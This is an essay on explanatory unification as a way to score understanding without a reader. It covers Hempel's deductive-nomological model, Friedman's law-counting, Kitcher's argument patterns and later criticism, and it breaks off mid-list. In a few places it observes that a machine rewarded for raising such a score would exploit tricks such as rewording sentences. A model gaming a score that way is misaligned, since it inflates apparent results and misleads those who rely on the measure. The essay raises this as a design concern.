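# Explanatory unification as a measure of understanding that needs no reader

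## What a measure of understanding without a reader would have to do

Explanatory unification is the derivation of many accepted facts from few laws, patterns of argument or basic assumptions. It is central to one theory of understanding in the philosophy of science. Michael Friedman held in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974) that science makes the world more intelligible by reducing the number of separate facts that people have to take as given. Philip Kitcher defended a related view in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, in which the reduction is in the number of patterns of argument. In the usual example, a physicist derives the orbits of the planets, the fall of a stone and much of the behaviour of gases from the small set of laws in Newtonian mechanics. How unified a body of knowledge is depends on which statements follow from which, so a person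 or a program could in principle work it out without asking anyone whether they feel they understand.

The possibility has a practical use, because a computer can check a result that nobody understands. For example, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified a machine-found proof of the hypothesis as correct, but people find the proof almost unreadable, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI had already released 722 machine-written manuscripts on open problems in October 2026. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) objected that a theorem enters mathematics only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, which takes scarce human attention. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as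 something that people can share, follow and gain insight from. One can dispute that definition, since the theorems are established either way, and still agree that these proofs lack something.

The obvious way to find out whether people can understand a result is to watch them try. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) describes doing this for software in the 1980s, when he analysed transcripts of programmers thinking aloud as they maintained code. He hopes that some of the lessons carry over to proofs. But such studies take up readers' attention, which is already scarce. Nobody could repeat them for several hundred manuscripts, let alone for every draft a machine produces. A score computed from the result alone would not need readers. Whether such a score is possible depends on an older dispute about whether logic can define understanding or psychologists can only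 observe it.

### Explanation as derivation from laws

The modern debate starts from *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim 1948), which treats an explanation as an argument. The conclusion, or explanandum, describes what is to be explained. The premises, or explanans, state particular circumstances and general laws. In the paper's first example, a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, and its column drops for a moment and then rises. The circumstances include the glass tube, the mercury that partly fills it and the hot water. The laws are that glass and mercury both expand when heated, mercury considerably more, and that glass conducts heat poorly. It follows that the mercury sinks at first, because the glass warms and widens before the heat reaches the mercury, and then rises, because the mercury expands more than the glass did.

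Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The conclusion must follow deductively from the premises. The premises must contain general laws, and the derivation must need those laws. The premises must be testable by observation or experiment, and they must be true. This is the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means "concerning laws"), and it covers the explanation of laws as well as events. For instance, we explain Galileo's law of free fall by deducing it from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation together with the mass and radius of the earth.

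None of the four conditions concerns a person who reads the argument. Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*, defended leaving that person out. In ordinary speech, to explain something to someone is to make it intelligible to that person, so the same account may succeed with one listener and fail with another. Similarly, an argument that fully satisfies a beginner in geometry may not count as a proof to a mathematician, yet logicians define proof without referring to people. Hempel wanted to define explanation in the same way. He wrote that expressions such as "comprehensible" "do not belong to the vocabulary of logic" but to the psychology of explaining. One of his anecdotes shows that an explanation can satisfy someone without stating a law. A man could not see why his house went cold whenever he watched television in winter, and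 he was satisfied when he heard that the set stood under the thermostat and warmed it, which shut off the heating.

Hu (2021), in *Hempel on scientific understanding*, points out that Hempel repeatedly said explanation aims at understanding. In 1966 Hempel described this aim as an objective kind of insight that comes from systematic unification, a view close to the one Friedman gave eight years later. To make Hempel's position consistent, Hu suggests judging explanations by whether they work for ideal scientists, who start out puzzled and can tell whether each premise is true, see whether the conclusion follows, and apply the laws elsewhere. An explanation that works for one of them works for all, so its quality does not vary with the audience even though understanding is a state of mind. Hu concedes that Hempel never gave this argument himself.

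### Friedman's reply

Friedman agreed that a theory of explanation should be objective, but he denied that this was a reason to leave understanding out. He thought the word "pragmatic" had been used in two senses. It can mean "psychological", having to do with people's thoughts and attitudes, or "subjective", varying from one individual to another. A notion can be psychological without being subjective, and his example is rational belief. Belief is a state of mind, but if certain evidence makes it rational to believe a sentence, it makes it rational for anyone, "and not merely for this or that individual". Understanding might be psychological but objective in the same way.

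This argument shows that an objective notion of understanding is possible, but it does not supply one. Someone who calls a belief rational can point to the evidence for it, and Friedman still had to say what one could point to in the case of understanding. He reached his answer partly by eliminating the candidates available at the time.

Hempel himself proposed that an explanation provides understanding by showing that the event was to be expected. But a falling barometer gives good grounds for expecting a storm and no insight into why storms happen. The proposal works even less well for laws, because a law does not occur at a time and so nobody can literally expect it beforehand. At most, one can have good reason to believe that a law holds, and as Friedman observed, one can have that and still not know why it holds.

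A more popular idea was that explanation reduces the unfamiliar to the familiar, as when the kinetic theory describes a gas as tiny billiard balls. But physics often explains familiar things by less familiar ones, such as the reflection of light by the behaviour of electromagnetic waves. Familiarity is also not the same as understanding, since most people are familiar with their refrigerators but could not say why they work. Hempel had similarly pointed out that the darkness of the night sky is familiar, yet astronomers still had to explain it. Friedman extended the criticism to Michael Scriven's view that an explanation must connect the puzzling thing to something the questioner already understands. Explanations in fundamental physics are not worse for ending in particles whose behaviour nobody can explain further.

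The view that Friedman called "intellectual fashion", a label he admitted was uncharitable, is harder to dismiss. Stephen Toulmin held that each scientific tradition treats certain phenomena as natural and in need of no explanation, and explains other things by relating them to these. N. R. Hanson described how these standards change: scientists first treat a new theory as a black box for making predictions, then as a grey box, and finally, once it has connected separate fields, as a glass box that defines what understanding means. Friedman granted that the history of science gives this view considerable support. His objection was mainly a proposal about research. He wanted a sense of understanding in which Newton, Maxwell, Einstein and Bohr had all provided it, and he thought philosophers should try every way of finding one before accepting the fashion view.

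He drew three requirements from these failures. First, a theory of explanation should be general enough to include most of the theories that everyone regards as explanatory. The familiarity view fails this requirement because it would disqualify contemporary physics. Second, the theory should be objective, so that what counts as an explanation does not depend on the changing tastes of scientists or periods. The fashion view fails this requirement. Third, the theory should connect explanation with understanding by specifying what kind of understanding explanations give and how they give it. The deductive-nomological model is objective but gives no satisfactory account of this connection.

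His own proposal needs a few definitions. The corpus, K, is the set of statements that a community accepts at a given time and whose unification someone wants to score. (Friedman's K contains only law-like statements, along with every law-like statement that follows from them.) A derivation is a sequence of statements, each of which is a premise or follows from earlier ones by a stated rule. A brute fact is one that people accept without deriving it from anything else in the corpus.

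Using the kinetic theory of gases, a physicist can apply the laws of mechanics to molecules and derive the Boyle-Charles law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Friedman argued that if the theory did only that, it would add nothing to anyone's understanding, because it would replace one brute fact with another. But the same laws also yield Graham's law of diffusion and, within limits, the heat capacities of gases, so one brute fact replaces three. They also yield Kepler's laws for the planets and Galileo's law for falling bodies, which reduces the number of brute facts further.

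Understanding on this account is global, in that it belongs to the relation between a law and everything else in the corpus. Nobody has to find the basic law natural or obvious, and it may be as odd as quantum mechanics. The proposal therefore lends itself to a score that is a count and doesn't depend on a reader's reaction to any particular law.

The weak step is the one from the count to understanding. Friedman asserted that a world with fewer independent phenomena is easier to comprehend, "other things equal", but he offered no evidence about what people in fact comprehend. The qualification also matters, because a theory may rest on very few assumptions and still reach its results only through derivations too long for anyone to follow. Formal mathematics is an extreme case. Nearly everything in it follows from the same handful of axioms, so counting brute facts is not enough to distinguish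 the clear theorems from the opaque ones.

### Grades of independence

One could give up on objectivity and let the questioner decide what counts as explaining. Bas van Fraassen came close to this. In his theory, as Kitcher presents it, an explanation answers a why-question, which has a topic, a set of alternatives to contrast it with, and a relation that settles which facts are relevant. The alternatives affect what an answer explains. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that that was where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks instead of something else, but not why he robbed at all. Van Fraassen placed no restriction on the relevance relation, however. For any two true statements, A and B, we can therefore define a relation that makes A, and only A, relevant to the question "why B and not its opposite?" Then A explains B. Kitcher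 and Wesley Salmon concluded that without some limit on relevance any truth can explain any other.

So a score must be independent of the questioner to some degree, but "objective" can cover claims of very different strength. In the weakest sense, the score is independent of individual taste, so any two people who apply the measure to the same corpus get the same result, whatever they find natural. In a stronger sense, it is independent of a community's language and beliefs, so translating the theory into a different vocabulary or starting from different accepted statements would not change it. In the strongest sense, it is independent of human cognition altogether and would hold for any reasoner, including one with a memory and an attention span quite unlike ours.

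Friedman claimed less than the strongest grade. He wanted a sense of the comprehensible that is constant for "a relatively large class of people", and he explicitly called understanding a psychological notion. His measure is meant to be independent of individual taste, and he also hoped the standard would hold for every period of the history of science. But the corpus in his definition is whatever the scientific community accepts, so the score can change when the community changes what it accepts. Kitcher later raised the more general question of whether a single standard of explanatory relevance holds for all sciences and all times, or whether each science and each epoch has its own.

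A program can still compute the score without a reader once someone has fixed the corpus and the language. But the score may depend on choices that readers made earlier, and it may mean nothing for other kinds of minds.

### What a usable score must pass

The measure first needs a fixed unit of counting. Friedman saw that it is unclear what makes something one law rather than two. Joining the Boyle-Charles law, Graham's law, Galileo's law and Kepler's laws with "and" turns a list of laws into a single sentence. If one person counts that sentence as one law and another counts it as several, they will get different scores from the same corpus, and the measure lacks even the weakest grade of independence.

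People can exploit a unit even when everyone agrees on it. If the agreed unit were the sentence, a long conjunction would score very well while unifying nothing. This is spurious unification, a high score that comes from a trick of formulation with no common structure behind it. The deductive-nomological model had the same weakness, since a conjunction of two laws entails each of them without explaining either. Such tricks may be rare when philosophers compare theories that scientists proposed for other reasons, but anyone who rewards a machine for raising the score should expect to see them often.

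A good measure should also not credit derivations that nearly everyone agrees explain nothing. Kitcher lists the standard examples, including the derivation of a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the derivation that a sample of salt dissolved because a magician had hexed it. Both appear to satisfy the deductive-nomological model. Any successor to that model has to exclude them by its own rules, without relying on a person to remove them.

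Last, the score has to agree with what people come to understand. A measure could have a fixed unit, resist every known trick and reject the hexed salt, and still measure only tidiness. Ruling that out requires evidence about people, such as whether those who study the more unified of two accounts can then answer more questions about the subject or apply its ideas to a new problem. The measure therefore has to be tested on readers at least once, even if computing a score needs no reader.

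## Counting independent laws: Friedman's procedure

Friedman built his procedure on the gas example, in which the laws of mechanics, applied to molecules, replace three brute facts. The Boyle-Charles law states that the pressure of a gas times its volume is proportional to its absolute temperature. Graham's law states that light gases diffuse faster than heavy ones, at rates inversely proportional to the square root of their molecular mass. Each gas also has a specific heat capacity, the heat needed to warm a given quantity of the gas by one degree.

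The kinetic theory treats a gas as many molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. The molecules exert pressure on the walls of a container by striking them, and it follows from mechanics that the pressure times the volume is proportional to the total energy of their motion. If temperature measures the average energy of motion, the Boyle-Charles law follows. Light and heavy molecules have the same average energy at the same temperature, so the light ones must move faster, in the ratio that Graham's law gives. Warming the gas means adding energy to the molecules, which determines the heat capacity of the simplest gases.

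The reduction from three brute facts to one is slightly overstated, because the derivations also assume that temperature measures molecular energy. Philosophers call such an assumption a bridge law because it links the vocabularies of two theories. Roche and Sober, in *Explanation = unification?*, point out that bridge laws can cancel the reduction. If two laws each need their own bridge law, replacing them with mechanics and two bridge laws raises the count from two to three. In the gas example, one bridge law serves all three derivations, so the count still falls.

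### What makes one law

Counting sentences would let a long conjunction count as a single law. Friedman saw that we can't fix this by counting a conjunction of four laws as four because it is logically equivalent to a set of four sentences, since every sentence is equivalent to a set of any finite size. Let S be a law and P anything that follows from it. Then S is equivalent to the pair "P" and "if P, then S". The laws of mechanics, for example, are equivalent to the Boyle-Charles law together with "if the Boyle-Charles law holds, then the laws of mechanics hold". Adding the corresponding pair for Galileo's law gives four sentences, and we can keep adding pairs indefinitely.

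Friedman's solution was to consider the grounds for accepting each part. One sentence is acceptable independently of another if there are sufficient grounds for accepting it that are not also sufficient grounds for accepting the other. Measurements of pressure, volume and temperature are enough to establish the Boyle-Charles law but not mechanics, so the law is acceptable independently of mechanics. But the only reason to believe "if the Boyle-Charles law holds, then the laws of mechanics hold" may be that one already believes mechanics, in which case this conditional is not a separate part.

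Friedman admitted that he had nothing "very illuminating" to say about this notion, but he gave two conditions that it should satisfy:

1. No sentence is acceptable independently of something that it entails.
2. A sentence that is acceptable independently of P is also acceptable independently of any stronger sentence that entails P.

Both conditions assume that sufficient grounds for accepting a sentence are also sufficient grounds for accepting whatever follows from it. Independent acceptability can hold in one direction but not the other. Mechanics entails the Boyle-Charles law, so mechanics is not acceptable independently of the law, but the law is acceptable independently of mechanics.

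The remaining definitions build up to a count, relative to the corpus K:

- A partition of a sentence S is a set of sentences that is logically equivalent to S and whose members are each acceptable independently of S.
- A sentence is K-atomic if it has no partition. K-atomic sentences are the units of the count.
- A K-partition of a set of sentences A is a set of K-atomic sentences that is logically equivalent to A. Friedman assumed that every set has one.
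- The K-cardinality of A, or K-card(A), is the number of sentences in its smallest K-partition.
- S reduces A if adding S lowers the count, that is, if K-card(A ∪ {S}) < K-card(A).

Scientists have separate evidence for each of the Boyle-Charles law, Graham's law, Galileo's law and Kepler's laws, so the conjunction of the four has a partition and is not K-atomic. Friedman put its K-cardinality at "at least 4" (Kepler's laws alone are usually listed as three). If it is exactly 4, the set of four laws also has a K-cardinality of 4, and adding the conjunction doesn't reduce that number, because the conjunction splits back into the same four laws. Adding the laws of mechanics instead reduces it from 4 to 1 if those laws together are K-atomic, because they entail all four laws and so are equivalent to the whole enlarged set.

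Friedman defined explanation by applying this test to a law's own consequences. He wrote con_K(S) for the set of independently acceptable consequences of S, and proposed:

(D1) S₁ explains S₂ if and only if S₂ belongs to con_K(S₁) and S₁ reduces con_K(S₁).

He then decided that D1 was too strict. If mechanics explains Galileo's law, D1 implies that mechanics together with an unrelated law, say that copper conducts electricity, does not explain it. The combination splits into its two parts and so reduces nothing. Friedman thought that an irrelevant addition should not destroy a good explanation, and he weakened the definition:

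(D1′) S₁ explains S₂ if and only if some partition of S₁ has a member T such that S₂ belongs to con_K(T) and T reduces con_K(T).

Mechanics can now explain as one part of the combination. (A K-atomic law has no partition, so D1′, taken literally, prevents it from explaining anything by itself. Such a law has to count as its own single part.) Roche and Sober doubt that the change was desirable, because the added law may have nothing to do with what is being explained.

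### Kitcher's objection

Two years later, Kitcher showed in *Explanation, conjunction, and unification* (1976) that the definitions exclude many real explanations. Roche and Sober give a similar argument. Suppose a law X splits into two parts, A₁ and A₂, each acceptable independently of X. X entails both parts, so both belong to con_K(X). Together they are equivalent to X, so con_K(X) already entails X. Adding X therefore adds no content and leaves the smallest K-partition unchanged. Since the count does not fall, X explains nothing under D1, which means that only K-atomic laws can explain.

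Many explanations combine several laws. Kitcher's example is the law of adiabatic expansion, which describes how a gas behaves when it expands without taking in heat. The first law of thermodynamics implies that such a gas loses internal energy equal to the work it does, and the Boyle-Charles law relates its pressure, volume and temperature. Together, the two laws explain the adiabatic law. But each is acceptable independently of the other, and by Friedman's second condition each is also acceptable independently of their conjunction. The conjunction is therefore not K-atomic, and D1 implies that it does not explain the adiabatic law or anything else.

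D1′ doesn't help, because it tests whether a single part entails the explained law on its own. That works when the other part is unnecessary, as in the copper example. Here, neither the Boyle-Charles law nor the first law of thermodynamics entails the adiabatic law by itself.

The same difficulty threatens Friedman's main example. He described the laws of mechanics as a conjunction, and the 4-to-1 calculation works only if that conjunction is K-atomic. To derive the orbits of the planets, a physicist needs the laws of motion, which relate force to acceleration, and the law of gravitation, which specifies the force. If each has independent evidence, the conjunction is not K-atomic, and on Friedman's account Newtonian mechanics does not explain the orbits.

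Roche and Sober also show that D1 involves little counting. It is equivalent to saying that X explains Y when X entails Y, Y is acceptable independently of X, X is K-atomic, and X has at least two consequences that are acceptable independently of X and of each other. The count after adding X is then always one. This version is attractive because a deeper theory does not displace a shallower one. If physicists derived a K-atomic law from something more fundamental, the law would still explain its own consequences.

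Kitcher's objection is to Friedman's definition of explanation, D1, and does not affect his measure of K-cardinality. D1 fails for joint explanations because it compares X with a set that already contains the parts of X. To measure only how unified a corpus is, one could skip that comparison and compute the K-cardinality of the whole corpus. The Boyle-Charles law and the first law of thermodynamics would then count as two laws, and the adiabatic law would add nothing to the total. But computing this simpler score still requires K-atomic laws to count.

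### Removing the idle parts

Gemes argued in *Explanation, Unification, & Content* (1994) that a narrower notion of a sentence's content makes Friedman's account immune to Kitcher's counterexamples. Roche and Sober reply that no conjunction is K-atomic on Gemes's definition either, so the objection stands.

Their own repair changes which consequences are compared. They say that X relevantly entails Y if X entails Y in the ordinary sense and the entailment depends on every occurrence of a non-logical term in X. The entailment does not depend on an occurrence if X still entails Y whatever term of the same grammatical type replaces it. For example, "F and G" entails F, but F still follows whatever replaces G, so the entailment is not relevant. In general, a conjunction does not relevantly entail its conjuncts.

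In the amended theory, X explains Y if X relevantly entails Y, Y is acceptable independently of X, and X reduces the set of independently acceptable sentences that it relevantly entails. A pair of laws no longer belongs to the set it has to reduce. Suppose the pair relevantly entails three independently acceptable laws. The set of three has a K-cardinality of 3, and adding the pair lowers it to 2, so the pair explains all three. Kitcher's example counts as an explanation only if the two gas laws have suitable consequences besides the adiabatic law, and Roche and Sober assume that they do. If the adiabatic law were the only such consequence, adding the pair would raise the K-cardinality from 1 to 2.

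This is closer to the original idea of unification than D1 is, since two laws must replace more than two to count as unifying. But relevant entailment depends on how a sentence is worded. Roche and Sober's own example of a relevant entailment runs from "if F then G, and F" to G, where every term in the premise is needed. Yet "if F then G, and F" is logically equivalent to "F and G", which does not relevantly entail G. The conjunction of Graham's law and the Boyle-Charles law can therefore be rewritten as "if Graham's law holds, then the Boyle-Charles law holds, and Graham's law holds", which relevantly entails the Boyle-Charles law. The requirement that the count must fall may still keep the rewritten sentence from explaining that law, but the ban on conjunctions explaining their conjuncts is no longer enough to do so. Roche and Sober allow that their version may have a technical flaw and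 expect that someone could fix it. A scoring program would need the fix, because a system would learn to rewrite sentences this way if doing so raised its score.

### Whose evidence?

Roche and Sober think a different problem is more serious. They make independent acceptability precise by counting evidence E as sufficient for accepting S when the probability of S given E is above some threshold c of at least one half. Both of Friedman's conditions can then be proved.

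Anna and Ben are hypothetical physicists who accept exactly the same K-atomic laws, L₁, L₂ and L₃, where L₃ entails the other two. Anna has separate evidence for each law, while Ben has evidence only for L₃ and accepts L₁ and L₂ because they follow from it. L₁ and L₂ are therefore independently acceptable for Anna, so L₃ reduces two laws to one and explains both. For Ben, L₃ explains neither because it has no independently acceptable consequences. Similarly, if physicists had learned mechanics from the planets and derived the gas laws before anyone had measured a gas, mechanics would not have explained the gas laws until someone did.

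Roche and Sober think evidence should affect whether people are justified in believing that L₃ explains L₁, but not whether it does. They observe that one event can cause and explain another long before anyone finds out. An explanatory derivation also normally contains laws and their consequences, not the experiments that support them. The argument from causes is only suggestive, because Friedman was concerned with laws rather than events, and he could reply that understanding belongs to a community and so depends on what it knows. That reply would justify making explanation relative to a corpus, but it would not justify different results for Anna and Ben, who have the same corpus. Moving from individuals to communities does not remove the problem, because two communities, or two members of one, can differ in the same way.

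If the only ground for accepting each theorem in a mathematical library is its derivation from the axioms, then no theorem is acceptable independently of the axioms, and D1 implies that the axioms explain none of them.

More evidence can also split a law that looked like a single unit. Salmon (1990), in *Scientific Explanation*, divided Newton's law of gravitation into three laws by the size of the bodies. The motions of the planets and the moon support the law for pairs of astronomical bodies. Falling apples support it for an astronomical body and a small one, and Henry Cavendish's torsion-balance experiment supports it for two small bodies. So Newton's law is not K-atomic, and virtually any universal law seems to split this way too. On this account, experiments that confirm a law in new areas can remove its power to explain.

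In a letter that Roche and Sober quote, Friedman replied to Salmon that people usually accept the parts of such a law only because they follow from the whole. If people have tested the parts directly, he wrote, the general law is "just a summary of what we already know". This reply protects laws whose parts nobody has tested separately, but people have tested the parts of Newton's law of gravitation separately. Roche and Sober add that the letter seems to conflict with D1, because it suggests that a general law explains its parts when they lack independent support, and under D1 a law never explains such consequences.

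One could instead define independent acceptability by possible evidence, so that S is acceptable independently of Q if some possible evidence, under some assignment of probabilities, would be sufficient for S and not for Q. Anna and Ben then get the same result. But Roche and Sober prove that S is now acceptable independently of Q whenever S does not entail Q, because if S can be true while Q is false, some possible evidence would make S certain and Q certainly false. "All copper conducts electricity" then splits into a law about copper in Europe and a law about copper everywhere else, since neither entails the whole. Every other law splits too, so no law is K-atomic and none explains anything. The corpus also has no K-cardinality, because there are no units to count. Roche and Sober tried also requiring evidence to raise the probability of what it supports, but universal laws still split.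 They leave open whether another account of acceptability would do better.

Friedman's count therefore has only the weakest grade of independence from the reader. Two people will get the same result, whatever they find natural, if they agree on the corpus, the evidence for each statement in it and the threshold for acceptance. A program would need all three as input, so a list of accepted statements would not be enough. It would also need laws that the evidence has not already split into independently acceptable parts, and Salmon's example suggests such laws are rare. Kitcher kept the goal of unification but counted patterns of argument instead of laws.

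## Counting argument patterns: Kitcher's procedure

Students can often state Newton's laws or Maxwell's equations but still be unable to do the exercises at the end of the chapter. Thomas Kuhn pointed out that such students do not understand the theory, and Kitcher proposed an account of what they lack. A student who can do the exercises knows which statements to start from, what to substitute in them and how to derive the answer. On Kitcher's view, knowing a theory means having internalised its patterns of argument, and a measure of understanding should count those patterns instead of laws. Kitcher first worked out the idea in *Explanatory Unification* (1981) and added more detailed rules in his 1989 essay on explanation and causal structure.

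Some sciences also have hardly any laws to count. In the heyday of classical genetics, from 1910 to 1953, geneticists wrote mostly about particular genes in fruit flies, maize and bread mould. The only general statements about inheritance were Mendel's two laws, and much of the research concerned cases where those laws were false or did not apply. Yet genetics connected many facts, and Kitcher thought it did so by answering question after question in the same way.

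Counting patterns instead of laws avoids two of Friedman's difficulties. The derivation of the law of adiabatic expansion needs two independent laws, which is no longer a problem because laws are not counted. Anna and Ben, who accept the same laws on different evidence, now get the same explanations, because evidence does not enter the count. But the new count also ignores the number of brute facts, which Friedman's included. A physicist who applies one pattern to Mars and then to Venus needs separate data for each planet, so the number of brute facts can grow while the number of patterns stays at one. Kitcher claims only that repeated patterns reduce the number of types of fact that people have to accept as brute.

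### What a pattern consists of

Hempel treated an argument as a set of premises and a conclusion. Kitcher looks at the whole derivation, including the steps in between, because two arguments with different premises and conclusions may proceed in the same way. He describes this shared pattern in three parts.

The first part is a schematic argument, which is a sequence of schematic sentences. A schematic sentence is an ordinary sentence with letters in place of some of its non-logical words. For example, "Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anaemia" becomes "Organisms homozygous for A develop P". An organism is homozygous for an allele, or gene variant, if it has two copies of it. The second part is a set of filling instructions, which specify what may replace each letter. Here, the name of an allele must replace A and the name of a trait must replace P. The third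 part, the classification, lists which lines are premises, which lines follow from which, and by what rules.

An argument pattern consists of a schematic argument, filling instructions, and a classification. A derivation fits the pattern if it has as many lines as the schematic argument, if each line comes from filling in the corresponding schematic sentence according to the instructions, and if each line plays the role that the classification gives it.

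Ducheyne, in *Newton’s Notion and Practice of Unification*, reproduces a pattern from the 1981 paper for the motion of a single body. In slightly different words, it runs:

1. The force acting on α is β.
2. α has the acceleration γ.
3. Force equals mass times acceleration.
4. The mass of α times γ equals β.
5. δ = θ.

In the last line, δ stands for the position of the body and θ for a function of time. For a stone of mass m dropped from rest, the force is mg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and solving the equation in line 4 shows that the stone falls a distance of ½gt² in time t. For a weight on a spring, the force is proportional to the displacement and in the opposite direction, and the solution is a regular oscillation. The two derivations share only line 3 word for word, but a student who has learned one of them by this pattern has a good idea of how to start the other.

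Patterns differ in stringency, or how tightly they restrict the derivations that fit them. A pattern becomes more stringent when its classification fixes the logical structure more exactly, or when its sentences and filling instructions fix more of the vocabulary. Every argument fits a pattern if both constraints are completely relaxed. Tightening both completely leaves only a single derivation that fits, so the pattern no longer connects anything. The score has to include stringency because otherwise one trivial pattern that derives every fact from itself would win.

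Stringency depends on which substitutions a pattern permits, so a program cannot measure it by counting letters. Baron and Norton (2021) restate Kitcher's procedure in *Metaphysical Explanation* and point out that one could replace every non-logical word in the sickle-cell sentence with a letter, which gives "O's H for A D P". If the filling instructions allow only "organisms" for O, "homozygous" for H and "develop" for D, this schema permits exactly the same sentences as "Organisms homozygous for A develop P", although it has three more letters.

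### Four patterns from genetics

Kitcher's main illustration is a series of patterns for what he calls pedigree problems. These ask which traits to expect, and in what proportions, among the descendants of known parents. The earliest pattern, which he names after Mendel and dates to 1900, is as follows:

1. There are two alleles, A and a, of which A is dominant and a is recessive.
2. Individuals with AA or Aa have trait P, and individuals with aa have trait P′.
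3. The individuals in the pedigree have these genotypes (combinations of alleles): i₁ has G₁, i₂ has G₂, and so on.
4. An individual with alleles y and z passes y to any given offspring with probability ½.
5. Among the offspring of i₁ and i₂, the expected distribution of genotypes is D (and similarly for every other cross).
6. Among the same offspring, the expected distribution of traits is E (and similarly for every other cross).

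The filling instructions require names of alleles for A and a, names of traits for P and P′, names of individuals for the i's, allele combinations for the G's, and explicit lists of frequencies for D and E. According to the classification, the first four lines are premises, and whoever uses the pattern must also show that the genotypes in line 3 fit the traits observed in the pedigree. Line 5 follows from lines 3 and 4 by the rules of probability, and line 6 follows from lines 5 and 2.

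Suppose a gardener crosses two pea plants that each have one allele for round seeds, which is dominant, and one for wrinkled seeds. Each parent passes on either allele with probability ½. A quarter of the offspring should therefore have two round alleles, half should have one of each, and a quarter should have two wrinkled alleles, so three quarters should have round seeds. The same argument works for the height of the plants or the colour of the seeds once the gardener changes the names of the traits and alleles.

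The pattern covers only traits that depend on one gene with two alleles and complete dominance. The next one, Refined Mendel, allows any number of genes and alleles. Its second line lists the trait for each possible combination, so it also covers partly dominant alleles and genes that mask the effects of other genes. It also needs the premise that genes at different locations on the chromosomes pass to the offspring independently. If both parents have one dominant and one recessive allele for each of two genes, the chance that an offspring shows both recessive traits is ¼ × ¼, or 1/16.

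This answer is wrong when the two genes lie close together on the same chromosome, because such genes tend to be inherited together. The third pattern, named after the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, replaces the independence premise with a blank. For each pair of locations, the geneticist fills in the probability p that alleles at those locations are inherited together. It is 0.5 for genes on different chromosomes and between 0.5 and 1 for genes on the same chromosome. If each parent has its two recessive alleles on the same chromosome and p is the same for both parents, the chance of an offspring with both recessive traits is p²/4. This is 1/16 when p is 0.5, as before, and 1/4 when p is 1 and the two genes never separate.

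The Watson-Crick pattern makes two further changes. First, the probability of ½ in line 4 also becomes a blank, which allows for meiotic drive, where an allele gets into more than half of the offspring. Second, the link between genotypes and traits, which the earlier patterns take as a premise, becomes a conclusion. A biologist derives it from the DNA sequences of the alleles, the proteins that cells make from them, and the effects of those proteins on cells and on the developing organism. Kitcher admitted in 1989 that biologists could not yet complete this derivation for any trait. In several cases they could derive the proteins, but they knew too little about cells and development to derive the trait. Sickle-cell anaemia was one of the closest cases.

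Kitcher calls a universal premise a "maxi-law" if it belongs to a pattern and contains no blanks. Refined Mendel has two maxi-laws about the transmission of genes, Morgan's pattern has one, and Watson-Crick has none. Over this period, geneticists could answer more and more pedigree problems, using successive versions of one pattern. Someone who assessed genetics by its general laws might miss this and think the subject was losing its unity. Kitcher concludes that the generality of a science may lie in its patterns of derivation.

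Chemistry developed in a similar way. In the early nineteenth century, chemists following John Dalton derived the proportions by weight in a compound from its formula and the atomic weights. Water contains two hydrogen atoms of weight 1 for each oxygen atom of weight 16, so the ratio of hydrogen to oxygen is 1 to 8. These chemists took the formulas as premises. Later chemists derived the formulas from valences, which are rules about how many bonds each element forms, and then derived the valences from the arrangement of electrons in atoms. Kitcher calls this explanation extension, meaning that a premise in the old pattern becomes a conclusion in the new one.

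### From patterns to a score

Kitcher assumes that the corpus K is consistent and contains everything that follows from it. The procedure then has four steps:

1. List the acceptable systematisations of K. A systematisation is a set of derivations that gets some members of K from others. It is acceptable if every step is deductively valid and every premise belongs to K.
2. For each systematisation, find its generating sets. A generating set is a set of patterns such that every derivation in the systematisation fits at least one of them. Keep only the generating sets that are complete, in the sense explained below.
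3. From these, choose the generating set that does best on the criteria of unification. This is the basis of the systematisation.
4. Rank the bases. The systematisation whose basis ranks highest is the explanatory store, E(K).

For a community that accepts K, a derivation is an acceptable explanation of its conclusion if it belongs to E(K). Examining a derivation alone therefore can't show whether it is explanatory, because that depends on what else one can derive in the same way and on which other sets of patterns are available.

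A generating set is complete if the systematisation includes every acceptable derivation that fits any of its patterns. Kitcher thinks that someone who accepts a derivation of the path of Mars as an explanation, but rejects a derivation of the path of Venus by the same pattern, has incoherent views about explanation. Completeness also stops people from picking the derivations they like, citing a single pattern that happens to cover them, and ignoring everything else the pattern yields. The patterns and the corpus together determine which derivations belong to the systematisation, so anyone who wants to leave out Venus has to write the exception into the filling instructions. The replies to the hexed salt and the tower depend on completeness, because it determines what else a person must accept after accepting one bad derivation.

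Ducheyne objects that Newton did not work like this. Newton first established an inverse-square force for the planets and moons and only later extended it to all bodies, so his earlier patterns were incomplete. But completeness is relative to what a community accepts at a given time. Newton was adding statements to K, and one would have to reapply the procedure after each addition.

Ducheyne's second example is more troublesome. At the harbour of Batsha, in what is now Vietnam, the water neither rises nor falls on certain days. Newton explained this by supposing that two equal tides reach the harbour from different directions, six hours apart, and cancel each other. Other harbours need different assumptions, so Ducheyne concludes that there is no standard pattern for tides. That goes too far, since patterns have blanks so that one can fill in local circumstances, as with the stone and the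 spring. But a blank that accepts any local circumstance makes the pattern much less stringent. Whether Newton's treatment of the tides is highly unified then depends on how much weight stringency gets.

The first and third steps are also impossible to carry out literally. K contains all its own consequences, so it is infinite, and nobody can list every way of deriving some of its members from others. Kitcher uses the procedure to choose between systems that people have proposed. He judges each system by the best set of patterns anyone has thought of, and allows that people can justifiably overlook a better one. A program that follows him can therefore compare two given systems, but the result may change if someone later finds a better set of patterns for the system that lost.

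### The comparison rules

Kitcher says that unifying power increases with the number of conclusions, increases with the stringency of the patterns and decreases with the number of patterns. He does not combine these factors into a formula. Instead, he gives rules for cases where one system is at least as good as another in every respect:

- Rule (U) connects unification to explanation. Of two acceptable systems, choose S over S′ as the explanatory store if and only if S has more unifying power with respect to K.
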